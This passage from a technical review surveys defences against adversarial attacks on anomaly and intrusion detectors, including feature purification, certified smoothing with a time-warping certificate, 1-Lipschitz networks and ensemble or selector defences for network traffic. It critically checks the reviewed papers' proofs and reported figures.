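where $p_n$ is the vector of a patch in a clean image and $\tilde p_n$ is the vector of the same patch after a disturbance. The sum on the left teaches the network to undo disturbances, and the one on the right teaches it to leave clean vectors alone. For each reference photograph, Khan and Krawczyk make four copies with random noise and one that they attack with ten steps of PGD.

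The paper describes the defence as using only the reference photographs, but its training also depends on 50 additional photographs of good parts. These are used to train the DistanceProbe, the paper's substitute for the nearest-neighbour search, which the attack needs to produce the fifth copy. A user with only four photographs would need another way to make the attacked copies.

FeaturePurifier also reintroduces the risk of erasing the anomaly. The detector scores only the corrected vectors, and all training patches are normal, so nothing in training stops the network from moving a defective patch towards normal ones. The clean results show how much this happens. The table gives clean and robust values in percent, with four reference photographs and a budget of 8/255. Localisation is given as per-region overlap (PRO), which measures how well the map of suspicious areas covers the real defects.

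| Dataset | Measure | Undefended | PatchShift with FeaturePurifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD | AUROC | 97.5 / 25.8 | 97.7 / 76.2 |
| MVTec AD | Localisation | 92.4 / 11.3 | 91.9 / 64.4 |
| VisA | AUROC | 91.2 / 24.9 | 89.5 / 61.8 |
| VisA | Localisation | 92.5 / 20.7 | 91.3 / 72.1 |
| MPDD | AUROC | 78.7 / 32.1 | 76.3 / 59.4 |
| MPDD | Localisation | 90.5 / 5.9 | 84.4 / 59.2 |

On MVTec AD, the defence barely lowers scores on clean images. The largest drop on clean images is 6.1 points, for localisation on the metal parts of MPDD. So the defence erases few defects overall, perhaps because FeaturePurifier makes only small corrections to vectors that an attack has not disturbed.

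The robust figures come from an attack that targets DINOv2 and the probe without accounting for the defence. An attack that accounts for the defence lowers the AUROC further on MVTec AD and MPDD, but not on VisA.

On MVTec AD, robust AUROC rises with the number of reference photographs, from 65.1% with one to 72.9% with two, 76.2% with four and 82.6% with eight. The undefended detector shows no steady improvement, which suggests that the extra photographs help mainly by giving FeaturePurifier more to learn from. On VisA, robust AUROC barely rises after four photographs, from 61.8% to 62.0% with eight.

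Using a larger vision network did not improve robustness. On MVTec AD, robust AUROC was 76.2% with the smallest of three versions of DINOv2, which has 22 million parameters, compared with 68.0% for the version with 86 million and 69.8% for the version with 304 million. Khan and Krawczyk suggest that small changes to the input may grow as they pass through more layers.

They also tested each part of the defence alone. The values are again percentages under attack, with four reference photographs.

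| Defence | MVTec AD, AUROC | MVTec AD, localisation | VisA, AUROC | VisA, localisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 11.3 | 24.9 | 20.7 |
| PatchShift only | 53.7 | 40.1 | 46.5 | 62.0 |
| FeaturePurifier only | 78.4 | 52.8 | 62.5 | 59.6 |
| Both | 76.2 | 64.4 | 61.8 | 72.1 |

FeaturePurifier detects defective parts at least as well alone as with PatchShift. Adding PatchShift lowers the AUROC on MVTec AD by 2.2 points, little more than the standard deviation of 1.9 between repeated runs of the combined defence. But PatchShift improves defect localisation by 11.6 points on MVTec AD and 12.5 on VisA, probably because the medians remove isolated errors from the map.

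### The cost of each defence at test time

Purification adds work for every image a detector checks, whereas adversarial training adds it only once, before the detector goes into use. Lo and colleagues measured the effect on speed with 32 by 32 colour images on a single graphics card:

| Defence | Images per second | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18,000 | |
| PrincipaLS | 15,600 | −13.3% |
| APAE | 4,000 | −77.8% |
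| SOAP | 3,100 | −82.2% |

An image takes about 1.15 times as long with PrincipaLS, 4.5 times as long with APAE and 5.8 times as long with SOAP. APAE and SOAP are slow because they run a new search for each image, while PrincipaLS only multiplies by matrices it has learned. The autoencoder in this test was very small, and in a larger one the same matrix operations would take up a smaller share of the time.

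AdvRAD replaces the detector with a diffusion model, so its speed depends mainly on how many times the model runs. Removing the noise step by step would take 100 runs per image with the standard setting. Cao and colleagues found that a single run was enough for an accurate reconstruction, and repeated runs can add errors.

PatchShift runs DINOv2 and searches the memory bank eight times per image. A graphics card can process the eight versions of the image in parallel, but the total computation is still about eight times that of the undefended detector. FeaturePurifier alone runs DINOv2 once and adds a small network. Based on the results under this attack, FeaturePurifier alone is the better choice for a production line that only has to reject defective parts. PatchShift's extra computation is easier to justify if an inspector needs to see where the defect is.

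## Defences that come with a proof

All the robustness results so far depend on the attack used to measure them, and a better attack might lower them. A certified defence instead comes with a proof that no change to an input within a certain distance, called the certified radius, can alter the detector's decision.

### What a certificate guarantees

If a detector flags a photograph of a cracked part with a certified radius of 0.3, no change to the photograph smaller than 0.3 can make the detector pass it as normal, whatever the attacker knows or tries.

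The guarantee also applies to an input that may already have been altered, which matters because an operator sees only the input that arrives. If the detector judges that input normal with a radius of 0.3, it would also judge every input within that distance normal. An attacker who changed the original by less than 0.3 therefore cannot have hidden an anomaly that the detector would otherwise have caught.

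A certified decision can still be wrong. A detector that never raises an alarm has an unlimited certified radius for every input, so the share of certified inputs means little unless detection performance is reported with it. Certified accuracy counts only decisions that are both correct and certified.

The radius also applies to only one distance measure. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel can change thousands of pixel values, so a certificate for small straight-line distances may not cover the shift.

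### Percentile smoothing

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an input and combines the model's outputs. For a classifier, it returns the most common class. Anomaly scores are numbers, so it could return their mean instead, but a few extreme scores can change the mean substantially. A guarantee for the mean therefore requires known limits on the score, and an autoencoder's reconstruction error may have no useful upper limit.

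Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, solved this problem for systems that locate objects in photographs by using a percentile instead of the mean. For an anomaly score $s$, the smoothed score is

$$h_p(x)=\sup\{u:\Pr[s(x+\eta)\le u]\le p\}$$

where $\eta$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every input number. In words, $h_p(x)$ is the value below which a share $p$ of the noisy scores lie. With $p=0.5$, it is their median. The detector raises an alarm if $h_p(x)$ is above the threshold $\tau$.

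The proof uses a property of Gaussian noise. Suppose an event has probability $q$ when the noise is centred on $x$. If an attacker moves the input to $x'$, at most a distance $r$ away, the probability stays between

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(q)-\tfrac{r}{\sigma}\right)\quad\text{and}\quad\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(q)+\tfrac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

As before, $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. The probability changes most if the event depends only on the position along the line from $x$ to $x'$, because the attacker then shifts the whole bell curve by $r/\sigma$ standard deviations in the only direction that affects the event.

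The bound on the smoothed score follows in three steps:

1. Let $\overline p=\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)+r/\sigma)$. By definition, at least a share $\overline p$ of the noisy scores around $x$ are no higher than $h_{\overline p}(x)$.
2. Around $x'$, this share can fall to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(\overline p)-r/\sigma)$ at worst, which is exactly $p$.
3. So at least a share $p$ of the noisy scores around $x'$ are no higher than $h_{\overline p}(x)$, and $h_p(x')$ cannot exceed that value.

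The same argument in the other direction, with $\underline p=\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-r/\sigma)$, gives

$$h_{\underline p}(x)\le h_p(x')\le h_{\overline p}(x)$$

For $p=0.5$, $\sigma=0.5$ and $r=0.25$, the shift $r/\sigma$ is 0.5, so $\underline p=\Phi(-0.5)\approx0.31$ and $\overline p=\Phi(0.5)\approx0.69$. The attacker can move the median no lower than the original 31st percentile and no higher than the original 69th.

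Suppose the alarm threshold is 1. If the median of the noisy scores is 1.4 and the 31st percentile is 1.2, the alarm is certified, because the median under attack would still be at least 1.2. If the 31st percentile were 0.9, the detector would still raise the alarm, but without a certificate for this radius. For an input judged normal to be certified, the 69th percentile must be at or below 1.

The largest certified radius for an alarm depends on the share $q$ of noisy scores at or below the threshold:

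$$r=\sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\Phi^{-1}(q)\right)$$

If 20% of the noisy scores are at or below the threshold, the radius is about 0.42. Increasing $\sigma$ enlarges the radius only if the scores stay on the right side of the threshold despite the extra noise.

Nobody can compute the percentiles exactly, so the detector estimates them from a limited number of noisy copies and allows for sampling error. With 1,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, it would use roughly the 263rd lowest score, instead of the 309th, as a lower limit for the 31st percentile. The certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong, which the user chooses in advance.

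The method works with any existing detector, and the proof still holds if a denoising network first removes some of the noise. But like the purifiers above, a denoiser might also erase the anomaly.

### Allowing for shifts in time

Straight-line distance does not suit time series well. The series (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0) contain the same spike one step apart, but the distance between them is about 1.41. Dynamic time warping (DTW) aligns the two series so that the straight-line distance between matched readings is as small as possible. The alignment must keep the readings in order, but it may match one reading to several neighbouring ones. The DTW distance between these two series is 0.

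In *Fortifying Time Series*, Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first certificate for DTW distance. They start from the radius $r$ that percentile smoothing provides, then look for an $e$ small enough that every series within DTW distance $e$ of the input is also within straight-line distance $r$ of it.

They use the Keogh lower bound, a quick calculation that never exceeds the true DTW distance. It surrounds the original series $x$ with an envelope. At each time step $i$, the upper edge $U_i$ is the highest reading within $w$ steps, and the lower edge $L_i$ is the lowest. The bound measures how far another series $x'$ goes outside this envelope:

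$$LB(x,x')=\sqrt{\sum_i\big(\max(0,\;x'_i-U_i,\;L_i-x'_i)\big)^2}$$

For $x=(0,0,1,0)$ and $w=1$, the upper edge is (0, 1, 1, 1) and the lower edge is 0 throughout. The shifted series (0, 1, 0, 0) lies between them, so the bound is 0. If its spike were 1.2 high, the bound would be 0.2.

The slack at step $i$, as Liu and colleagues call it, is the most an attacker can move the reading without leaving the envelope, $\Delta_i=\max(U_i-x_i,\,x_i-L_i)$. Let $R=\sqrt{\sum_i\Delta_i^2}$ be the combined slack and $M$ the largest single slack. If $r\le R$, a series can be further than $r$ from the original and still have a Keogh bound of 0, so the DTW radius is 0 and there is no certificate.

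If $r>R$, the attacker has to leave the envelope to get beyond $r$. Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker uses up all the slack and then adds an excess $d$ at the step with the most slack. This gives

$$r^2=R^2-M^2+(M+d)^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad e=d=\sqrt{M^2+r^2-R^2}-M$$

With $M=0.1$, $R=0.3$ and $r=0.5$, the formula gives $\sqrt{0.17}-0.1\approx0.31$.

However, an attacker can get beyond $r$ with a smaller Keogh bound by spreading the excess over several steps instead of concentrating it at one. Nine steps with a slack of 0.1 each give the same values of $M$ and $R$. Moving each reading by 0.167 gives a total distance of $3\times0.167=0.5$, but each reading is only 0.067 outside the envelope, so the Keogh bound is 0.2. The proof therefore does not support a radius of 0.31.

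The argument can be repaired, but it yields a smaller radius. Any series $x'$ can be moved back into the envelope over a distance of $LB(x,x')$, and every series in the envelope is within $R$ of the original. So

$$\|x'-x\|\le R+LB(x,x')$$

and a series further away than $r$ has a Keogh bound greater than $r-R$. The supported radius is $e=r-R$, or 0.2 in the example. The two formulas agree only if all the slack is at one step. Both are positive exactly when $r>R$, so the correction shrinks the published radii but does not change which inputs have a certificate.

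### Results for time series

Liu and colleagues smoothed three existing detectors on eight datasets, using windows of 50 time steps, 1,000 noisy copies, $\sigma=0.5$ and the median. They measured performance mainly with point-adjusted F1. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies caught, and ranges from 0 to 1. The point-adjusted version is more generous because it counts a whole anomalous period as caught if the detector flags any moment in it.

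The table shows the results for COUTA, a one-class detector. The radii are those published, calculated with the formula that overstates them.

| Dataset | F1, undefended | F1, smoothed | Mean DTW radius | Share of inputs certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMAP (spacecraft) | 0.794 | 0.961 | 0.037 | 51.1% |
| MSL (Mars rover) | 0.911 | 0.706 | 0.057 | 55.9% |
| SMD (servers) | 0.675 | 0.624 | 0.083 | 78.0% |
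| SWAN (solar data) | 0.780 | 0.738 | 0.022 | 14.5% |
| CREDITCARD (payments) | 0.192 | 0.003 | 0.232 | 99.9% |
| WATER (water quality) | 0.515 | 0.598 | 0.070 | 95.2% |
| UCR-1 (single series) | 0.672 | 0.949 | 0.177 | 69.4% |
| UCR-2 (single series) | 0.886 | 0.842 | 0.022 | 38.8% |

On the payment data, nearly all of the smoothed detector's decisions are certified, but the detector is useless, with an F1 of 0.003. Most of the certificates guarantee only that it will keep missing fraud or passing ordinary payments.

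Smoothing raised clean F1 in 13 of the 24 combinations of detector and dataset and lowered it in the other 11. The changes can be large in either direction, so the paper's description of minimal degradation does not fit every case. On the water data, for example, F1 for the TimesNet detector fell from 0.778 to 0.550.

Long windows and data with many sensors are harder to certify because $R$ grows with the number of readings. A slack of 0.1 at each reading gives an $R$ of 0.32 for 10 readings and 1.41 for 200. With 1,000 copies and $\sigma=0.5$, $r$ cannot exceed about 1.23, so no certificate would be possible for 200 readings. When Liu and colleagues lengthened the window on the server data from 10 to 200 steps, the share of certified inputs fell from 92.6% to 41.1%.

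The same limit of 1.23 casts doubt on some of the published radii. A DTW radius cannot be larger than the $r$ it comes from, yet at this noise level the largest radii for DeepSVDDTS, the third detector, are between 2.2 and 2.4 on three datasets. 1,000 copies could not support radii that large at the stated confidence, though those runs may have used different settings.

More noise usually gave larger radii, but too much harmed detection. On the server data, raising $\sigma$ from 1 to 2 increased COUTA's mean radius from 0.121 to 0.456 but lowered its F1 from 0.673 to 0.315.

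Liu and colleagues also attacked COUTA with a method designed for DTW distance, using a budget of 1.0. They compared their defence with randomised smoothing certified for ordinary distances. The table shows F1 scores.

| Dataset | Undefended, no attack | Undefended, attacked | Ordinary smoothing, attacked | DTW-certified defence, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSL | 0.896 | 0.694 | 0.672 | 0.784 |
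| SMD | 0.575 | 0.253 | 0.392 | 0.464 |
| WATER | 0.516 | 0.240 | 0.423 | 0.525 |
| UCR-1 | 0.682 | 0.084 | 0.761 | 0.948 |

The reported gain of up to 18.7% is 18.7 percentage points over the other certified defence, from 0.761 to 0.948 on UCR-1. The gain over no defence is much larger.

None of these results is guaranteed, because the attack budget of 1.0 is larger than any radius that Liu and colleagues certified for COUTA on these four datasets with the standard settings. A stronger attack could do more damage.

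The DTW certificate cannot have caused the improvement either, because calculating a radius does not change whether the detector raises an alarm. The difference must come from how the two defences process the noisy copies, perhaps because one uses a percentile and a denoiser. On UCR-1, smoothing had already raised F1 to 0.949 even when there was no attack.

### Networks whose output changes slowly

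A detector can do without noisy copies if its score cannot change faster than its input. Such a function is called 1-Lipschitz:

$$|f(x')-f(x)|\le\|x'-x\|$$

APAE's reconstruction error has this property if its search finds the best code, but the search may fail. *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Béthune, Novello and colleagues, 2023) detects anomalies with a network that has the property by construction. Each layer multiplies its input by an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without stretching them, and then sorts small groups of the resulting numbers by size. Neither operation can increase the distance between two inputs, so the network can't either.

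OCSDF trains the network to output $f(x)$, the signed distance from an input $x$ to the edge of the normal data. The distance is positive inside the normal region and negative outside, so the anomaly score is $-f(x)$. If the threshold is at the edge and an anomaly has $f(x)=-0.8$, an attacker has to change the input by at least 0.8 to make it pass as normal. A very unusual input therefore needs a larger change than a borderline one.

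Training needs points outside the normal region, and OCSDF makes them itself:

1. It draws random points from the whole range of possible inputs. For images, these are random pixel values.
2. It moves each point along the network's gradient towards the current edge of the normal region. It stops at a random stage of the journey, so that the points end up at different distances from the edge.
3. It trains the network to separate these points from normal data, then repeats the process with the updated network.

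These points play the same role as pseudo-anomalies, but they do not have to resemble real defects. The training loss for an input with label $y$, which is $+1$ for normal data and $-1$ for artificial points, is

$$L=\lambda\max\big(0,\;m-y f(x)\big)-y f(x)$$

The first term, with weight $\lambda$, penalises points on the wrong side of the edge or within a margin $m$ of it. The second pushes the outputs for the two groups as far apart as possible. Since the output cannot change faster than the input, the gap between two outputs cannot exceed the distance between their inputs. Béthune and colleagues prove that the ideal solution equals the signed distance up to the constant $m$, provided the artificial points fill the space around the normal data.

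The 1-Lipschitz property also gives a lower bound on AUROC under attack. An attacker with a budget of $\varepsilon$ can raise a normal input's score or lower an anomaly's score by at most $\varepsilon$. The certified AUROC is the share of pairs in which the anomaly's clean score exceeds the normal input's by more than $2\varepsilon$, with a gap of exactly $2\varepsilon$ again counting as half. In the earlier example with normal scores of 0.2 and 0.3 and anomaly scores of 0.6 and 0.7, a budget of 0.2 leaves one win, two ties and one loss, so the certified AUROC is 0.5. This calculation needs only the clean scores and covers attacks on both normal inputs and anomalies.

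Béthune and colleagues trained a separate detector for each class of MNIST and CIFAR-10. The table gives the average certified AUROC, in percent, for attack budgets measured in straight-line (L2) distance.

| Dataset | No attack | 8/255 | 16/255 | 36/255 | 72/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.5 | 93.2 | 89.9 | 78.4 | 57.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.4 | 53.1 | 48.8 | 38.4 | 22.5 |

On clean MNIST images, OCSDF scored slightly higher than the 94.8% of Deep SVDD, a standard one-class detector without a certificate. On CIFAR-10, Deep SVDD was clearly better, with 64.8%. The averages again cover widely different results for individual classes. At 72/255, the certified AUROC was 96.2% for the digit 0 but 14.1% for the digit 2.

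These budgets are small. The largest, 72/255, is about 0.28, whereas the $L_\infty$ budget of 25/255 that Lo and colleagues used on MNIST allows a straight-line distance of up to about 3.1. A detector with a useful certificate at 0.28 can still perform poorly under a stronger attack, and Mirzaei and colleagues cite OCSDF when discussing detectors whose performance drops substantially.

OCSDF is also limited on photographs, because differences in pixel values poorly reflect differences in content. When Béthune and colleagues trained it on cats and used dogs as anomalies, the clean AUROC barely exceeded 55%. It did better on tabular data, where it ranked seventh on average among 15 methods.

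### Certificates for network traffic

The features in a network traffic record can measure different things, such as packet size and connection duration. Ordinary smoothing adds the same amount of noise to every feature and certifies the same radius in every direction, so a single sensitive feature can keep the radius small for all the others.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BARS*, fit the noise to each feature. In the simpler of their two versions, feature $i$ receives Gaussian noise with standard deviation $w_i$. If at least a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies receive the same verdict, with allowance for sampling error, that verdict holds for every change $\delta$ with

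$$\sqrt{\sum_i\left(\frac{\delta_i}{w_i}\right)^2}\le\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

Suppose $p_A$ is 0.9, and $w_i$ is 0.1 for packet size and 0.4 for duration. An attacker who changes only one of these features can move packet size by up to 0.13, or duration by up to 0.51, without affecting the verdict.

BARS first adjusts the relative amounts of noise so that noisy copies lie close to the decision boundary in as many directions as possible. It then searches for the overall noise level that gives the largest average radius on the training data.

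Wang and colleagues tested BARS on three traffic analysers, including Kitsune, a group of autoencoders trained only on harmless traffic. They report larger certified regions than existing methods for all three. They measure the size of a region by averaging the radius over all features, which can overstate robustness. If the detector ignores a feature, the noise and radius for that feature can grow, raising the average without making any other feature safer.

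The second version of BARS allows other shapes of noise, but its guarantee is less useful because the theorem requires noise around the altered input that depends on the attacker's change, which the defender does not know. The guarantee for the simpler version has no such condition.

For Kitsune, BARS certifies only traffic that the detector accepts as harmless. The certificate can show an operator that a small change did not turn an alarm into an acceptance, but it does not measure how many of the attacks Kitsune detects could evade it after a small change.

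The more recent *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) restricts the noise to features that an attacker can set directly, of which there are 14 to 27, depending on the dataset. It applies this to classifiers built from large language models, which read the features as text. These classifiers learn from labelled attacks, so the results may not carry over to one-class detectors.

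Training on noisy copies had the largest effect on certified accuracy. Without it, certified accuracy was between 14% and 57% on the CIC-IDS-2018 and HIKARI-2021 datasets. With two noisy copies of each training example, it rose to between 68% and 100%. On a third dataset, RT-IoT2022, it took four copies of each example to reach 69% with one language model and 76% with the other.

The choice of features made less difference. Li's method beat smoothing over all features by up to 72 percentage points, but the classifier in that comparison had been trained with noise in the controllable features only. When the training noise matched the test noise, the advantage on CIC-IDS-2018 shrank to 4 to 19 points. Adding noise to randomly chosen features gave results within 2 points of Li's method on average.

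The median certified radius was between about 0.45 and 0.96, depending on the noise level and dataset. This covers a change of 0.05 in every controllable feature at once, which is a straight-line distance of 0.19 on CIC-IDS-2018 and 0.25 on HIKARI-2021. But some of the features that Li counts as controllable by attackers are flags with a value of 0 or 1. Switching one flag is a distance of 1, so the certificate does not cover it for a typical input.

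Adding or removing a packet is also hard to express as a small numerical change. Yan, Liu and colleagues, in *CertTA*, distinguish additive changes, such as longer packets and delays, from discrete ones, such as inserting dummy packets. Inserting one packet into a list of packet sizes shifts every later size by one position, so the new list may fall outside a small radius around the original. Distance in feature space also doesn't determine whether an attack still works after a change.

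### Comparing the certificates

The table puts the main results side by side. BARS is missing because its radius differs between features.

| Defence | Distance | Reported guarantee | Network runs per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCSDF | Straight-line, all pixels | AUROC of at least 78.4% on MNIST and 38.4% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.14 | 1 |
| Liu and colleagues | DTW, all readings in a window | Mean radius of 0.011 to 0.351 at σ = 0.5, overstated by the formula | 1,000 |
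| Li | Straight-line, controllable features only | Median radius of about 0.45 to 0.96 | 220 |

Guarantees cannot be ranked by radius alone. A distance of 0.14 spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image changes each number by less than one brightness level out of 255. A distance of 0.45 spread evenly over 14 traffic features changes each feature by 0.12, or 12% of its range. A DTW radius of 0.14 would cover more than a straight-line radius of the same size, because it also includes small shifts in time.

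The effect on clean-data performance depends on the defence. OCSDF replaces the detector, so a user loses the difference between its performance and that of a better uncertified detector. On CIFAR-10, OCSDF scored 7.4 percentage points lower than Deep SVDD. Smoothing keeps the existing detector, but its effect on clean performance is hard to predict and needs testing on the data in question.

Smoothing also requires far more computation. A sensor that produces one window a minute may leave enough time for 1,000 runs, but a busy network link probably does not. An operator could run the ordinary detector on everything and compute certificates only for selected inputs, but the guarantee applies to the smoothed detector's decision, which may differ from the ordinary detector's.

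## Defences for network intrusion detectors

Certificates for traffic analysers, such as those from BARS, cover small changes to the numbers in a traffic record. A real attacker can change those numbers only through the packets they send (the units in which a network carries data), and many small changes cannot be produced this way.

### Feature space and problem space

Most network intrusion detectors read numbers that a program has computed from each connection, such as its duration, packet count and bytes per second, rather than the packets themselves. Feature space is the set of all possible lists of these numbers, and problem space is the set of real packet sequences behind them. For images the two spaces are nearly the same, because the model reads the pixels directly. Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection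 Systems*, point out that the program that computes the features typically has no gradient. An attacker can work out how the features should change, but not which packets would produce that change.

Many altered records could not come from real traffic. Suppose a connection carries 10 packets and 6,000 bytes in 2 seconds, or 3,000 bytes per second. FGSM changes each number separately, so it might return 10.3 packets, 6,100 bytes, 1.9 seconds and 2,900 bytes per second. But a packet count must be a whole number, and 6,100 bytes in 1.9 seconds is about 3,200 bytes per second, not 2,900.

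*Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini, 2025) lists further constraints on attackers. For example, flags and port numbers have fixed meanings, so a careless change to them can break the connection. The intrusion also has to keep working. An attacker who spreads a flood of requests over a whole day may hide it, but the flood no longer overwhelms the server.

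Tests in feature space can therefore exaggerate the danger of an attack that relies on records real traffic could not produce. They can also understate the danger when a real attacker can make large changes, such as inserting hundreds of dummy packets, that a small perturbation budget rules out. A defence may do well in these tests by learning to spot impossible records instead of disguised intrusions.

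*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) states that its attacks alter normalised features and do not show that anyone could send packets that match the altered features. The same caution applies to most of the other studies here.

### Earlier defences and their mixed results

Ennaji and colleagues sort earlier defences into two groups. Some change how the detector is trained, mainly by adding altered traffic to the training data. Others change the model or add components around it, such as ensembles of classifiers, filters that simplify the input, detectors that reject altered traffic, and methods that compare an input with the typical shape of the data. They find that researchers rely heavily on adversarial training and often test a defence on a single dataset or a few types of attack.

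Results also conflict on whether ensembles withstand attacks better than single classifiers. Alatawi cites Rigaki and Garcia, who found that they did not necessarily do so, and Debicha and colleagues, who found that they did. Ennaji and colleagues review work by Jmila and colleagues, who trained classifiers on data with added random noise. The noise made the classifiers more resistant to some attacks but lowered their performance on UNSW-NB15, a widely used set of traffic records.

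Only one of the recent studies below, by Bunzel and Siwakoti, defends a detector trained only on harmless traffic. The others defend classifiers trained on labelled intrusions.

### Adversarial training with a penalty for each layer

Nasir, Javed and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection*, extend adversarial training with a method called LARAR. It measures how strongly an attack changes the output of each layer $l$ of the network:

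$$V_l=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\frac{\|h_l(x_i')-h_l(x_i)\|}{\|h_l(x_i)\|}$$

Here $h_l(x_i)$ is the layer's output for record $x_i$, $x_i'$ is the altered record, and $B$ is the number of records in the batch. If the output is a vector of length 10 and the attack moves it by 1.2, the record contributes 0.12.

The network has two hidden layers, and LARAR adds $0.3\,(w_1V_1+w_2V_2)$ to the training loss. The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ start at 1 and change during training, which is meant to penalise the more vulnerable layer more heavily. Other terms keep the gradients and the last hidden layer's output similar for clean and altered records. A small extra classifier on each hidden layer also learns to recognise intrusions.

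The test used UNSW-NB15 and a budget of 0.3 standard deviations per feature. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 94.2 | 12.5 | 8.9 | 15.3 |
| Adversarial training | 94.9 | 27.0 | 28.7 | 38.3 |
| LARAR | 95.0 | 31.5 | 33.2 | 42.5 |

LARAR is 4 to 5 percentage points more accurate than adversarial training under each attack. But under PGD it classifies only a third of cases correctly, while random guessing between the task's two classes would get half right. The undefended network also has twice as many units in each hidden layer as LARAR, so the defence is not the only difference between them.

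PGD was weaker in this test than its budget allowed. It took ten steps of 0.01, so after its random start it could move each feature by at most 0.1, while FGSM moved each feature by the full 0.3. This may be why both defended networks did better under PGD than under FGSM. Larger PGD steps could lower their accuracy further.

The layer weights also work against their purpose. The gradient of the loss with respect to $w_l$ is $0.3V_l$, which is never negative, so training keeps lowering both weights, even past zero. They ended at −19.3 and −19.1. When a weight is negative, the loss falls as $V_l$ rises, so training rewards that layer's sensitivity to attacks.

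The change of sign probably came early. With the published settings, the optimiser can lower a weight by about 0.001 per step, and one pass through the training data takes about 1,030 steps, so both weights would reach zero after about one of the 20 passes. The sensitivity of the two layers still fell by 20% and 34% during training, so the other loss terms must have outweighed the reward. Nasir and colleagues attribute the largest single improvement to the adaptive weights, but the weights cannot have produced it in the way the paper describes.

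They also propose flagging an incoming record if $V_l$ is too high. But calculating $V_l$ requires both the clean and the altered version of a record, and a detector in use has only one of them.

### Choosing a defence for each record

An attack that defeats one defence may fail against another. Chen, Gungor and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, therefore train a selector to send each record to the most suitable of several defended networks:

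1. They train an undefended network and ten defences, including several kinds of adversarial training, training with random noise, and filters that simplify the input.
2. They alter records with nine attacks at four budgets, from 0.01 to 0.3.
3. For the records altered with a budget of 0.1, they determine which defence performs best and use its name as the label.
4. They train a model based on decision trees to predict this label from the record. To save work, it learns from only 1% to 50% of the records, depending on the dataset, chosen for how informative they are.
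5. In use, each record goes only to the defence that the selector picks.

The table compares SAGE with the undefended network and the best single defence for each dataset. It gives macro F1, in percent, on clean data and averaged over the nine attacks at the other three budgets. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class, so rare classes count as much as common ones.

| Dataset | Undefended | Best single defence | SAGE |
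|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | 90.7 / 35.8 | 88.7 / 76.2 | 94.8 / 85.0 |
| WUSTL-IIoT | 94.2 / 30.2 | 94.8 / 59.5 | 98.8 / 61.4 |
| X-IIoTID | 98.4 / 18.0 | 93.1 / 80.3 | 98.2 / 84.9 |
| Edge-IIoTset | 94.4 / 70.6 | 94.5 / 79.7 | 97.8 / 82.6 |

Most of the improvement over no defence comes from the individual defences, and choosing between them adds 2 to 9 points. SAGE also performs better on clean data than the best single defence on all four datasets. It takes about 1 millisecond per record, compared with 23 to 27 for trying every defence.

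Chen and colleagues report that SAGE improves F1 by an average of 201% over the best existing defences. This figure comes from the WUSTL-IIoT dataset alone, where average F1 rose by only 1.9 points. The 201% is an average of percentage gains, and most of it comes from one attack, DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters a decision. Under DeepFool, F1 rose from 2.1% to 40.5%, a gain of 1,800%. SAGE did worse than the best single defence under five of the nine attacks on that dataset.

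The test has other weaknesses. BIM and PGD gave identical results on every dataset, so the test effectively counts one attack twice. The selector's training and test records also appear to come from the same connections, altered by different amounts, so the test is a poor measure of how the selector would perform on new traffic. The reported score is a weighted average of the individual defences' F1 scores, which may differ from the F1 score of the complete system.

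SAGE is much less effective against attacks that were left out of the selector's training. When DeepFool was left out, F1 under DeepFool on WUSTL-IIoT fell to 1.0%. When CaFA, an attack designed to make only feasible changes, was left out, F1 under CaFA on Edge-IIoTset fell from 70.5% to 31.1%. These failures are hard to see in the averages over all attacks, which fell by only 1 to 6 points when DeepFool, CaFA and a third attack were left out.

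### Combining several classifiers

*AMDS* (Olukola and Rahimi, 2026) uses an ensemble of six classifiers, four of them based on decision trees. For each record, it computes how much the classifiers disagree, how uncertain their combined prediction is, and how far the record lies from harmless training traffic. It then uses a weighted sum of the three to estimate how likely it is that someone has altered the record.

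AMDS also estimates the kind of attack from the distance to harmless traffic. A large distance suggests random noise or a fixed offset, while a small one suggests an attack that searches for a harmful direction. The system then gives more weight to the classifiers that did best against that kind of attack in training. The table shows accuracy in percent on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a dataset with harmless traffic and six types of intrusion.

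| Test records | Ordinary ensemble | Adversarially trained ensemble | AMDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.3 | 99.3 | 96.3 |
| Five searching attacks, average | 92.5 | 92.0 | 91.0 |
| Random noise | 54.5 | 53.4 | 83.8 |
| Fixed offset | 49.1 | 48.9 | 55.2 |

AMDS is slightly worse than the ordinary ensemble on clean records and under the searching attacks, which include FGSM and PGD. Those attacks did little damage, probably because decision trees have no gradient for them to follow. The overall gain of 3.9 points comes entirely from better results under random noise and the fixed offset.

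The offset adds 5% of each feature's standard deviation to that feature, so it can turn a packet count into a fraction. AMDS's signals distinguish offset records from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.97. This may be partly because the offset creates impossible values, which an attacker who has to send real packets would not produce.

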